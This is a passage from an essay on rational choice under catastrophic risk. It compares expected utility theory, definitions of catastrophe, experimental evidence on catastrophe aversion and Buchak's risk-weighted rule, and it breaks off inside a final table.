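# Whether chances of catastrophe and risk profiles need different principles of rational choice

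## Two features of a risky act, and the standard theory of choice

Decision theory studies how a rational person chooses when the results of her acts are uncertain. Its standard theory, expected utility theory, ranks acts by the average of how good or bad their possible results would be, with each result weighted by its probability. When an act might end in disaster, a person may care about the chance of disaster or about the whole range of possible results. Philosophers disagree about whether a single average adequately accounts for both.

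Suppose a company has built a new technology and can either release it or hold it back. These two acts are Release and Hold. Release has a 0.999 probability of leading to an outcome with utility +10 and a 0.001 probability of leading to one with utility −5,000. Hold is certain to lead to an outcome with utility 0. An outcome is one way an act might turn out, including everything about it that the decision-maker cares about, and its utility is a number for how good or bad the decision-maker considers it. The company's utilities can reflect harm to people who never bought the product. According to the entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theory does not require preferences to be selfish.

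The expected utility of an act A, with possible outcomes o, is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} p_A(o)\,u(o)$$

where p_A(o) is the probability of o if one does A, and u(o) is its utility. For Release this gives 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−5,000) = 9.99 − 5 = 4.99. Hold gets 0, so by this measure the company should release.

The ranking of the acts depends on more than the order of the outcomes. If we replace −5,000 with −10,000, the order stays the same, but the expected utility of Release drops to −0.01 and Hold ranks higher. But the zero point and unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each doesn't change the ranking of the acts.

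The probability of 0.001 also needs explaining. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson contrasts two bettors. One bets on a single number at European roulette and can take her probability of winning to be 1/37. The other bets on a football match and has to guess how likely the midfielder is to get a red card. The roulette probability looks like an objective chance, one that holds whatever anyone thinks, whereas the football bettor has only a degree of belief, a measure of her own confidence. Even the roulette probability may not be an objective chance, because if the wheel is deterministic, the ball was always going to land where it did. Stefánsson therefore calls a probability "known" when a decision-maker finds it suitable to act as if she knew it.

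The company's 0.001 is known in that undemanding sense. For a new technology it is probably a degree of belief, though the phrase "chance of catastrophe" covers both degrees of belief and objective chances. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle connects the two by requiring someone who knows the objective chance of an event to set her degree of belief to match. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) defend this principle as a requirement of rationality. The averaging formula works the same way with either kind of probability, but as Beckstead and Thomas remark in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the difference may matter a good deal if chances can be valuable in themselves.

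### Chance of catastrophe and risk profile

An act's chance of catastrophe is the probability that it leads to a catastrophic outcome. The threshold for catastrophe is disputed, but suppose that −5,000 falls below it and 0 does not. An act's risk profile is the full probability distribution over its outcomes, including the spread and the worst and best cases.

Someone who knows an act's risk profile and which outcomes are catastrophic can work out its chance of catastrophe, but acts with the same chance of catastrophe can have different profiles. A coin flip between 10 and 0 has a different profile from a sure 4, though neither can end in catastrophe. The same is true of Release and Uneven Release, a variant in which the 0.999 probability is split evenly between an outcome worth 20 and an outcome worth 0. The expected utility of Uneven Release is 0.4995 × 20 + 0.4995 × 0 − 5, which is again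 4.99, and its chance of catastrophe is still 0.001, but the company now has about an even chance of gaining nothing.

| Act | Expected utility | Chance of catastrophe | Probability of some gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 4.99 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Uneven Release | 4.99 | 0.001 | 0.4995 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between 10 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A person could object to Release because of the 0.001 chance of catastrophe but not object to the coin flip. Another could prefer the sure 4 to the flip, and Release to Uneven Release, because they dislike spread in general. These attitudes are different, and expected utility theory doesn't represent either of them separately.

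### What the theory asks of preferences

One can state the theory as a rule for averaging or as a set of constraints on preference. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences among gambles fit the averaging rule, for some assignment of utilities, if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The first two require that she can compare any two gambles and that her rankings are transitive, that is, if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. The other two, continuity and independence, bear more directly on catastrophe and risk profiles.

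Continuity is the axiom that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the successful release (+10), B be Hold (0) and C be the catastrophe (−5,000). The gamble that is exactly as good as Hold has a 1 in 501 chance of catastrophe and a 500 in 501 chance of success. So the company should accept some risk of catastrophe for the sake of quite ordinary gains. Stefánsson gives a starker example in *Catastrophic Risk*. For some probability of success short of certainty, we should be willing to start a project that will raise global GDP by 0.1% if it goes well and will otherwise end in human extinction. Many people recoil from that. In defense of the axiom, he replies that the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, at some small risk of death.

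The 1-in-501 figure also shows what a number like −5,000 can mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach derives such numbers from the gamble between success and catastrophe that the company considers exactly as good as Hold. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 501 chance in that gamble, it lies 500 times as far below Hold as success lies above it.

Independence is the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Suppose the company prefers Release to Hold, and then learns that a regulator will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the regulator will buy the technology and the company's choice will make no difference. If it lands tails, the choice will stand. The company should still plan to release, because its choice matters only on tails. In the formula, the heads term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

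The averaging formula implies linearity, the claim that equal changes in an outcome's probability have equal value, whatever the starting probability. If the alternative to catastrophe is an outcome worth 0, cutting the probability of catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, and so is cutting it from 0.01 to 0. Stefánsson uses these two reductions to ask whether linearity is credible when the stakes are catastrophic, since eliminating a danger can seem worth more than slightly reducing a large one.

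The theory still allows ordinary caution about money. Daniel Bernoulli, who set out an early version in 1738, imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has more. But the theory doesn't allow caution about utility itself. It ranks the flip between utilities of 10 and 0 above a sure 4 and level with a sure 5.

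How severe that restriction is depends on what utility measures. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, distinguishes Bernoulli's version of the theory, which averages the goodness of outcomes, from Frank Ramsey's modern version, in which utility is an artificial quantity that may differ from goodness. Ramsey separated utility from goodness mainly to allow for people who prefer a safer option with less expected goodness. Broome thinks Bernoulli's version is correct.

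### Two defences

One traditional argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If a person takes the same gamble repeatedly, in independent trials, then by the laws of large numbers her average result is overwhelmingly likely to approach the expected utility of a single trial. Maximising expected utility is then a good policy for her to follow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several objections. People make many important choices only once or a few times. Real trials are often not independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. And a very high probability of approaching the average is not a guarantee.

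These objections make the long run close to useless as a defence when the danger is rare and large, as it is with release. If the company faces 1,000 independent choices of this kind and releases every time, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe and averaging 10 per choice. It has roughly the same chance of suffering exactly one catastrophe and averaging 4.99, and a 26% chance of suffering two or more and finishing below zero. It would take about 100,000 releases before the average typically fell within half a unit of 4.99, and a catastrophe of the worst kind would end the series.

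The other defence starts from the axioms. It has three premises: rational preferences obey the axioms, anyone whose preferences obey them can be described as maximising expected utility, and this description is true of that person. Only the second premise is a theorem. Critics have questioned the third, because other descriptions may fit the same preferences equally well, but most of the dispute is over whether rationality requires obeying the axioms.

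The argument for transitivity is the simplest. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefers A to C, will then pay to get A back, and so ends up where she started with less money. Stefánsson points to related arguments for independence, on which a person who violates it can end up worse off, by her own lights, over a series of choices than if she had complied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), how alternative theories fare over such series has become a major test of their rationality. Broome knows of no sound way to justify the theory except by defending its axioms one at a time. He grants that there are real reasons to doubt it, and claims only that it is nearer the truth than its competitors.

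### When a small chance decides

Expected utility theory takes unlikely disasters into account. Broome's example is a fire extinguisher. Your house will probably not burn down, but a fire would be so bad that, even discounted by its small probability, it may outweigh the price of the extinguisher. In the company's case, if the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the expected utility of Release falls to −0.02. The company should then hold, although release would turn out better 998 times in 1,000.

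Broome complained that scientists reporting on climate change concentrate on the most likely outcomes, when the unlikely ones may matter more. In more than half of the published estimates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report current at the time, doubling greenhouse gases had a more than 5% chance of eventually causing over 6.7°C of warming. The economist Martin Weitzman had concluded that the small risk of humanity's collapse or extinction should be our main worry.

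Broome argues that a possible catastrophe, however horrible or unlikely, dominates a decision only if its badness multiplied by its probability exceeds everything else at stake. Weitzman had assumed that the badness has no limit, but Broome answers that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only finite harm. In Broome's comparison, the likely course of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe that kills billions also amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, so the catastrophe does not dominate on expected deaths alone. Extinction would also prevent tens of trillions of future people from existing, which might make the catastrophe dominate, but many people doubt that a person's non-existence is bad at all.

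Even with the finite limit, expected utility theory can let a small chance of disaster override everything else, as when an outcome valued at −5,000 decides the company's choice at a probability of 0.002. Whether this happens in a given case depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

The theory gives no extra weight to catastrophe as such. If −5,000 counts as catastrophic and −4,999 does not, moving from −4,999 to −5,000 lowers expected utility by one unit times the probability of that outcome, just as any other one-unit loss with the same probability would. All sides can therefore agree that small chances of disaster matter, but they disagree about whether multiplying utility by probability captures how they matter. There are four main answers.

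1. Use expected utility for everything. Release and Uneven Release then tie exactly, both beat Hold, and anyone who disagrees should look again at the utilities or the probabilities.

2. Use one more general rule for everything, sensitive to the whole risk profile. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a person to give more weight to what happens in the worse cases. A cautious person who follows it can prefer Release to Uneven Release, or Hold to both, and can take the sure 4 over the flip for the same reason.

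3. Keep the averaging, but count chances among the things people care about. Stefánsson and Bradley reject chance neutrality, the thesis that, once it is settled whether something happens, the chance it had of happening no longer matters. A company with this attitude can regard its having exposed the public to a 0.001 chance of disaster as bad even if no disaster comes, so that "+10" was never a full description of success. The proposal attaches value to objective chances, which makes it awkward to apply where the 0.001 is only somebody's degree of belief.

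4. Use a separate rule for catastrophe. Stefánsson mentions the possibility of maximising expected utility for mundane risks and switching to something more cautious for catastrophic ones. The coin flip then goes to the ordinary average, while the cautious rule may forbid Release because of the 0.001 alone. A great deal then hangs on which outcomes count as catastrophic, because that line now decides which rule applies.

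## What makes an outcome catastrophic

On 11 November 2000 a fire in a funicular tunnel at Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people. The country observed two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares the fire with the 552 road deaths he reports for Austria that year. Few people would call those deaths a catastrophe, and he asks why not.

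He dates the fire to 2010, but it happened in 2000. His figure of 552 road deaths matches the Austrian toll for 2010 in *Basic road fatalities figures, European Union 2001*, a table from NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. The toll for 2000 was 976, according to the table *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*. The correction makes his puzzle harder, because road accidents that year killed more than six times as many people as the fire, rather than the roughly three and a half times his figures imply.

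Stefánsson tests three definitions of catastrophe on this contrast but doesn't choose one. The choice matters because only some of the definitions make catastrophe different from a bad risk profile.

### A threshold on utility

The philosopher Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, defines catastrophe in terms of utility. In the simplest version, as Stefánsson reports it, each person or group i has a utility function u_i and there is some value n such that an outcome o is catastrophic, according to i, just in case

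$$u_i(o) \le n$$

Peterson also considers versions that measure how far an outcome falls below the best utility possible in the situation, or below the highest expected utility available. In every version, whether an outcome is a catastrophe depends on i. A toddler's death is a catastrophe for the parents but not usually for society. Kaprun was a catastrophe for Austria but not for the world, while the Spanish flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, could reasonably count as a global catastrophe.

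Austria could set n so that the Kaprun fire falls below it and each individual road crash stays above it. But suppose 155 people die in a hundred crashes over four months. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on whether the deaths count as one outcome or many. Stefánsson thinks we might treat them as one catastrophic outcome if they all result from a decision to raise the speed limit. If no single policy caused them, it may be more natural to see many separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic. The way a society groups the deaths would then determine whether it applies any special rule it has for catastrophic risks.

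This problem shrinks if all the deaths that follow from an act belong to the same outcome. But it is then harder to draw the original contrast with a threshold. Suppose Austria cared only about the total number of people killed each year on its roads and in the funicular. The total for 2000 was 976 + 155 = 1,131. In 1995, 1,210 people died on the roads alone, so any threshold that counts 2000 as catastrophic also counts 1995.

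Austria's utilities can differ between the two years only if they reflect something besides the number of deaths, such as the shock of losing so many people at once. Peterson's definition permits that, but it then restates Austria's judgement that Kaprun was worse without explaining it.

### Fewer and larger losses

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compared risks, not outcomes. Let (p, k) be a risk with probability p of causing k deaths. By his definition, which Stefánsson takes from work published in 1980, (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if

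$$pk = p'k' \quad \text{and} \quad k' < k$$

A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one death for sure. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the first risk concentrates them in a rarer and larger event.

Strictly, this definition doesn't apply to the Kaprun fire, because the fire is an event and not a risk. Stefánsson therefore applies it to the risks from road and rail. If exactly one person died on the roads every day, and each day there were an independent 1/155 chance of a train accident that killed exactly 155, each risk would have an expected toll of one death a day, and the train risk would be the more catastrophic. Real Austrian road and rail traffic almost certainly had different expected tolls, in which case the definition doesn't rank them. Stefánsson thinks Keeney had a good reason for fixing the expected toll, because if it varied, a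 preference between two risks might reflect only the difference in expected deaths.

Stefánsson is more worried that the definition needs precise probabilities. Suppose we know only that a new technology has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people. Its expected toll is then anywhere from 100 to 10,000 deaths, so we can't identify a smaller, likelier risk with the same expected toll to compare it with. Stefánsson's own examples are artificial intelligence and geo-engineering, which people usually call catastrophic risks but which lack precise probabilities. Peterson's definition does better on this point, since an outcome can fall below n whether or not anyone knows its probability.

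Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend Keeney's idea to risks with more than two possible death tolls. If d and d′ are two uncertain numbers of deaths, d is more catastrophic than d′ when

$$E[f(d)] \le E[f(d')] \quad \text{for every concave function } f$$

where E is the average weighted by probability. A concave function of deaths that falls as deaths rise treats each further death as at least as bad as the one before. The condition guarantees that d and d′ have the same average, and that d is more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is then a preference for the less spread-out distribution, catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more spread-out one, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference.

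Their example is the American president and vice president, who don't fly together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, the possible death tolls have these probabilities:

| Deaths | One plane | Two planes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0198 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The expected toll is 0.02 either way, and someone averse to catastrophe chooses two planes. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly when one of the four available aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they all take one plane, there will almost certainly be no bereaved survivors. He thought society should encourage them to fly together, even though that is the more catastrophic choice in Keeney's sense.

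### A break with what came before

The legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe in 2004 as an event whose harm is "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. Stefánsson thinks this definition fits the Austrian case. The Kaprun fire was arguably discontinuous with what came before, but a single crash was not, and neither was a collection of crashes that together killed as many people as the fire.

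Posner's definition comes closest to ordinary usage, but it has odd results in some cases. If a funicular burned every few months, the tenth fire would fit the flow of events quite well, even if it killed as many people as the first. A harm that builds slowly enough is never sudden, however large it becomes. Because the definition includes the word "seem", whether an event counts as catastrophic also depends on what people are used to, which isn't obviously a reason to take more or less care.

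Peterson's and Keeney's definitions require no such break. On Peterson's definition, an outcome with utility exactly n is catastrophic, but the slightest improvement would make it non-catastrophic. On Keeney's, adding or removing one potential death can change how two risks compare.

### An attitude to spread, or something separate

On Keeney's definition, catastrophe aversion is an attitude to the spread of possible losses, which is part of an act's risk profile. It is narrower than a general dislike of spread. Release and Uneven Release differ only in their gains, so someone who cares only about the spread of losses has no reason to prefer one to the other.

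This attitude does not require a new theory of choice either. Suppose a decision-maker thinks that k deaths are bad to degree k^1.1, so that each further death is worse than the last. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths then has an expected badness of about 1.58, against 1 for a single certain death. She is averse to catastrophe in Keeney's sense, and she still maximises expected utility. She is risk averse about deaths in the way that Bernoulli's pauper is risk averse about ducats.

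A curved utility function can't always explain an aversion to catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that "fatality" can't be taken too literally in Keeney's definition, because some losses destabilise a society or an ecosystem and others don't. To capture this, k might have to stand for the total loss of welfare. But if utility measures welfare, as Broome believes it should, utility falls in proportion to k. Someone who still dislikes a wider spread of possible losses must then reject expected utility, and may want a rule such as Buchak's.

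If catastrophe is defined by a threshold or discontinuity, it could be a separate kind of outcome. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, shows what that might look like by replacing the standard axioms with a set that requires sensitivity to both low-probability and high-probability events. The rules that satisfy these axioms rank acts by a weighted average of expected utility and a criterion based on the desire to avoid unlikely and potentially catastrophic events.

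A little experimental evidence supports such a theory. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a "pill experiment" in which some people refused deals that had a positive average gain. Ordinary expected utility theory, with a suitably curved utility function, explains some of the refusals. Others fit no such function but fit a theory that takes more account of catastrophic events. This is weak evidence for any particular theory, since adding a second criterion makes almost any set of choices easier to fit.

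A definition alone doesn't establish that catastrophe needs its own rule of rational choice. Stefánsson suggests that it might be rational to use something other than expected utility theory for catastrophic outcomes if they are discontinuous with normal ones. But the challenge to expected utility theory requires a discontinuity in value, and Posner's is a break in the course of events. Austrians could regard the Kaprun fire as unlike anything before it and still accept a tiny risk of another such fire for the sake of skiing.

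### Whether people are averse to catastrophe

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed experiments on whether people mind one large accident more than many small ones, and found more evidence against this catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they tabulate, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion and three are mixed. These results run against the common assumption that the public is averse to catastrophe. In 1975, for example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept a much greater social impact from many small accidents than from rarer and more severe ones.

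Some studies asked people directly to compare one large accident with several small ones. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a 1984 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred to reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person rather than accidents that kill 300, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected toll by 10%. Members of the Swedish public had similar priorities in a 2012 traffic-safety study, but public administrators were divided, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

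Other studies used gambles. In the best known, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Under one, 400 would die for certain, while the other had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. When the experimenters described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In 2001 James Druckman gave people both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain result. Baruch Fischhoff varied the numbers but always described the losses as deaths, and at least 70% favoured the gamble every time.

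One result depends almost entirely on fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to choose between two ways of dividing a scarce serum among 100 islanders. One gave everyone a 10% chance of dying, and the other gave half of them a 5% chance and the other half a 15% chance. All but one person chose equal shares. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal shares make the death toll more spread out. But both options have an expected toll of 10, with standard deviations of about 3.00 and 2.96, and such a small difference is unlikely to explain the choices of 52 people. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

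The evidence for aversion is not very solid either. In a 1982 study, 100 of 118 people preferred sacrificing one anonymous person for certain to exposing each of 100 people to an independent 1 in 100 risk, but when Keller and Sarin repeated it, 42 of 53 preferred the gamble. A French study found strong aversion among 22 senior administrators, whose responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. A 2006 study found aversion to nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite. If the badness of k deaths is k^γ, aversion means that γ is above 1, and he estimated it at 0.84. By that estimate, one accident that kills six people is about as bad as four and a half accidents that kill one person each.

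Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that the choices in these studies were hypothetical, that people aren't used to acting as social planners, and that participants usually didn't have to consider what safety would cost. Most of the problems also involved fewer than 1,000 people. As an exception, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with an even chance of 400 deaths and with 200 certain deaths. Each has an expected toll of 200. Sunstein himself would give priority to the first, since losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. But Rheinberger and Treich list the choices in his study as catastrophe accepting.

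They think the most important explanation may be a dislike of unequal outcomes. If everybody dies or nobody does, no one is singled out, so the wish to avoid catastrophe can conflict with the wish to treat people equally. Another explanation is numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each further death as the total grows. *The Risks We Dread* reports four experiments that fit this. Participants were more afraid of a risk expected to kill 100 people in their town than of one expected to kill 10, but raising the toll to 1,000 made no significant difference.

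Dread may account for the contrast between nuclear and road accidents, since people have little control over nuclear accidents. Responsibility may matter too, because some of Rheinberger's subjects held the planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as a random act. People also tend to exaggerate small probabilities, which should make them more averse to rare disasters, but Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other factors outweigh this bias.

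Later experiments haven't overturned the review's findings. In *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, Taheri and Wang (2018) asked people to choose between rescue methods in imaginary fires, air crashes and marine accidents. The participants tended to choose the risky options.

In *The day after the disaster* (2022), Liang, Rakow and colleagues pooled seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a simulated world. In one village, a disaster struck once in 100 rounds on average and hit 90% of the houses. In another, it struck once in 10 rounds and hit 9%, so each house had a 0.9% risk per round in both villages. A third village was safe. When all three had about the same expected payoff, the students chose the village with rare, large disasters 30% of the time and the one with frequent, small disasters 29%. When the disasters did more damage, the shares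 were 23% and 25%. But the urge to move away was stronger after a large disaster. Each student lost points only when their own house was hit, so the even split shows little about how they would weigh other people's deaths. The stronger urge to move is more interesting, because the large disaster had not made their own position any more dangerous.

### What the evidence can show about rationality

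These results don't establish what a rational person should prefer. A survey can't refute the axioms of expected utility theory by showing that most people violate them, and it can't vindicate catastrophe acceptance either. The same survey answer may be a mistake for one respondent and rational for another. Someone who accepts the larger disaster because she can't take in the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000 has probably made a mistake by her own standards. Someone who accepts it because she won't single anyone out has a reason, and her choice may be rational once the description of the outcomes includes fairness.

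Evidence can do more to undermine arguments that rest on assumptions about what people are like. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises judging a catastrophic risk by its expected death toll alone. It argues that rational people are normally risk averse, as when they buy insurance, so a small chance of global catastrophe is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. But insurance makes sense because money matters more to people who have less of it. It doesn't follow that the thousandth death is worse than the first, and most people in these experiments apparently didn't think it was. The argument is stronger for extinction if the loss of future people counts, but then it depends on how bad the outcome is, not on risk aversion.

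A government still has to decide what to do when the public's attitudes differ from its own. In *When lives are in your hands*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and colleagues (1990) ask what attitude to risk such a decision-maker should adopt, and what she should do if people reject the axioms of decision analysis. They conclude that she should act against the people's wishes in some of the dilemmas they discuss, but are unsure about others.

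The experiments also largely do not test the threshold and discontinuity definitions, because nearly all the experiments vary the spread of deaths over only a modest range. All the results about trains, roads and serum are therefore consistent with the view that human extinction needs its own rule.

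## Weighing the whole risk profile

Lara Buchak's rule allows a person to dislike spread for its own sake. She claims that it can be rational to care about global features of a gamble, such as its minimum, maximum and spread, as well as how good and how likely each outcome is. Her rule makes no exception for catastrophe, so it applies to choosing a career in the same way as to releasing a dangerous technology.

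### Caring about the gamble as a whole

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak imagines two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can explain this preference only by supposing that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

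A defender of the theory could answer that utility is just whatever number makes the formula fit someone's choices. Buchak replies that if we get Bob's reasons wrong, we will wrongly predict some of his other choices. She cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If diminishing utility is the reason, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which seems absurd.

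In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt thinks the theorem is less damaging when we apply it to one person at one time. The theorem then applies only if she judges now that she should refuse the small bet even if she had, say, $100,000 more. Armendt says he would take the bet in that case.

On Buchak's own account of Bob, choosing means to one's ends takes three judgements. A person has to decide how much she values each end, how likely each act is to bring it about, and how far she will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory allows only one rational answer to the third question, because it ranks acts by their average utility, however widely their outcomes are spread. Buchak thinks rational people can answer it differently, just as they can want different things.

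### Building the rule

The expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome, plus p times the improvement from the worse to the better, where p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak multiplies the improvement by r(p) instead of p. The risk function r can vary from person to person, but r(0) must be 0, r(1) must be 1, and r can never fall as p rises. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's overview in *Buchak on risk and rationality*, Buchak also requires in her book *Risk and Rationality* that r be continuous and strictly increasing, so that r has no jumps and an improvement gets more weight whenever its probability rises.

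With more than two outcomes, we list them from worst to best, as x₁ to xₙ. We start with the utility of the worst and add each improvement in turn, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$REU(A) = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P_A(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

This is the act's risk-weighted expected utility. If r(p) = p, it equals ordinary expected utility.

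*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019), which later defends cautious climate policy, gives the example of a job at a start-up. The job has a 0.2 probability of an outcome worth 1, a 0.5 probability of 4, a 0.29 probability of 6, and a 0.01 probability of 7. So it guarantees at least 1, with a 0.8 probability of at least 3 more, a 0.3 probability of at least another 2, and a 0.01 probability of a final 1. Its expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. If r(p) = p² weights these probabilities, the three weights become 0.64, 0.09, and 0.0001, and the job is worth about 3.10.

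Her other example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth 0. The probability of success is 0.99 for law school and 0.1 for music school. Music school has the higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.99. With r(p) = p², law school is worth 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801 and music school is worth 0.1² × 10 = 0.1, so law school is much better. Success as a musician would have to be worth more than 98 to reverse this.

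The function p² is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises. A person with a convex risk function is cautious, because she gives disproportionately little weight to improvements she will probably not get. A person with a concave function, such as √p, is adventurous. With that function, music school is worth about 3.2 and law school still only about 1.

Buchak doesn't think every risk function is reasonable. Someone with these utilities would be too cautious if she chose law despite a 0.98 probability of succeeding as a musician, and too reckless if she chose music with only a 0.001 probability of success. Between those extremes, Buchak sees no argument that could bring everyone to the same attitude to risk.

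We can now apply the rule to Release. Its worst outcome is −5,000, and it has a 0.999 probability of improving on that by 5,010. With r(p) = p²,

$$REU(\text{Release}) = -5000 + 0.999^2 \times 5010 \approx -0.015$$

Hold is worth 0, so it narrowly wins. Uneven Release, which tied with Release on expected utility, now falls to about −5.00, because the company has only about an even chance of the improvement from 0 to 20. Under the same risk function, the coin flip between 10 and 0 is worth 2.5, so a person who follows it takes the sure 4.

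### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to expected utility theory is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The dollar amounts vary between versions. In the one below, people choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
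| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B and C to D. A typical chooser reasons that A guarantees a fortune and B might leave her with nothing, whereas she will probably get nothing from either C or D and may as well try for the larger prize.

No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). If C has a higher expected utility than D, then 0.11 × u($1 million) is less than that sum. The preferences also violate independence. A and B share a 0.89 chance of $1 million, and replacing that chance with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns A into D and B into C.

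Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, set out the model from her book, in which the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p². A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D 0.0121. In general, a person can have the Allais preferences only if

$$1 - r(0.99) > r(0.11) - r(0.10)$$

The left side is the weight she gives to cutting the chance of getting nothing from 0.01 to 0, and the right side is the weight she gives to cutting it from 0.90 to 0.89. With p², these weights are 0.0199 and 0.0021.

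Buchak's rule gives up linearity for catastrophes as well as for prizes. On expected utility theory, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth 50, and so is cutting it from 0.01 to 0. On Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the first cut is worth 49.5 and the second 99.5. A person can therefore value eliminating the danger more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it, without adding anything to her description of the outcomes.

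### The weight on a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose an act's worst outcome has probability e. In Buchak's formula, the utility of that outcome appears once by itself and once with a minus sign, in the first improvement, where it is multiplied by r(1 − e). Its total weight is therefore

$$1 - r(1 - e)$$

If r has a finite slope r′(1) at certainty, this is roughly r′(1) × e when e is small.

With r(p) = p², the weight is 2e − e², which is always less than 2e. This is because the probability that two independent trials of an act both do at least as well as x is the square of the probability that one does. So a person with this risk function values an act at the average result of the worse of two independent trials, and two trials can at most double the chance of a rare disaster.

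That is not much extra caution. For small chances, it is almost the same as keeping expected utility and treating the catastrophe as twice as bad, which gave Release an expected utility of −0.01, close to the −0.015 above. An observer who saw only that the company held back would struggle to tell whether it had an unusual attitude to risk or had an ordinary one and thought the catastrophe would be worse.

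Other risk functions give small chances of catastrophe much more weight. If r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), the weight on a worst outcome of probability e is √e, so a chance of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.032. This function is convex, continuous and strictly increasing. It also passes Buchak's two tests of reasonableness, since an agent with this function prefers music school when the probability of success in music is 0.98 and law school when that probability is 0.001.

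| Risk function | Weight on a 0.001 chance of catastrophe | Value of Release | Value of a coin flip between 10 and 0 | Highest chance of catastrophe at which Release is no worse than Hold |
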